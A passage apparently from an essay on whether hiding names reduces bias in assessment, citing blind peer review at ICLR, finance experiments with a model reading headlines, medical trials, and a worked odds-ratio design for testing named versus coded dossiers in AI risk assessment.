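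The claim about accuracy is the hardest to test because testing it requires knowing the right answer. Sun and colleagues used citations as a rough measure of quality. Papers that ICLR rejected under double-blind review later received fewer citations than those it had rejected under single-blind review, so double-blind reviewers may have been better at spotting weak papers. They may instead have been harsher on unusual papers, which often take longer to attract citations. In the finance experiments, hiding company names improved a model's reading of some headlines but worsened its predictions of credit downgrades.

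The human evidence gives a reason to expect names to matter in risk assessment. In the medical trials, the average ratio was 0.55 for the most subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but it fits the idea that knowing the treatment influences assessors more when they have more discretion. Risk assessors have more discretion than most when they estimate the probability of an event that has never happened.

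An operator could test this analogy directly by copying the medical design. A, B and C would each read redacted dossiers from several developers twice, once with codes and once with the real names restored, and with nothing else changed. Suppose A estimates a risk of 6% for Alder's system and 10% for Birch's with names, and 8% and 10% with codes. The odds ratio between the two systems is 0.57 with names and 0.78 with codes, so the ratio of odds ratios is 0.57 / 0.78, or about 0.73. A value below 1 means that the names made Alder's system look safer relative to Birch's. As in the subject substitution test, the results for B and C would help to distinguish the effect of A's tie to Alder from the effect of Alder's reputation.
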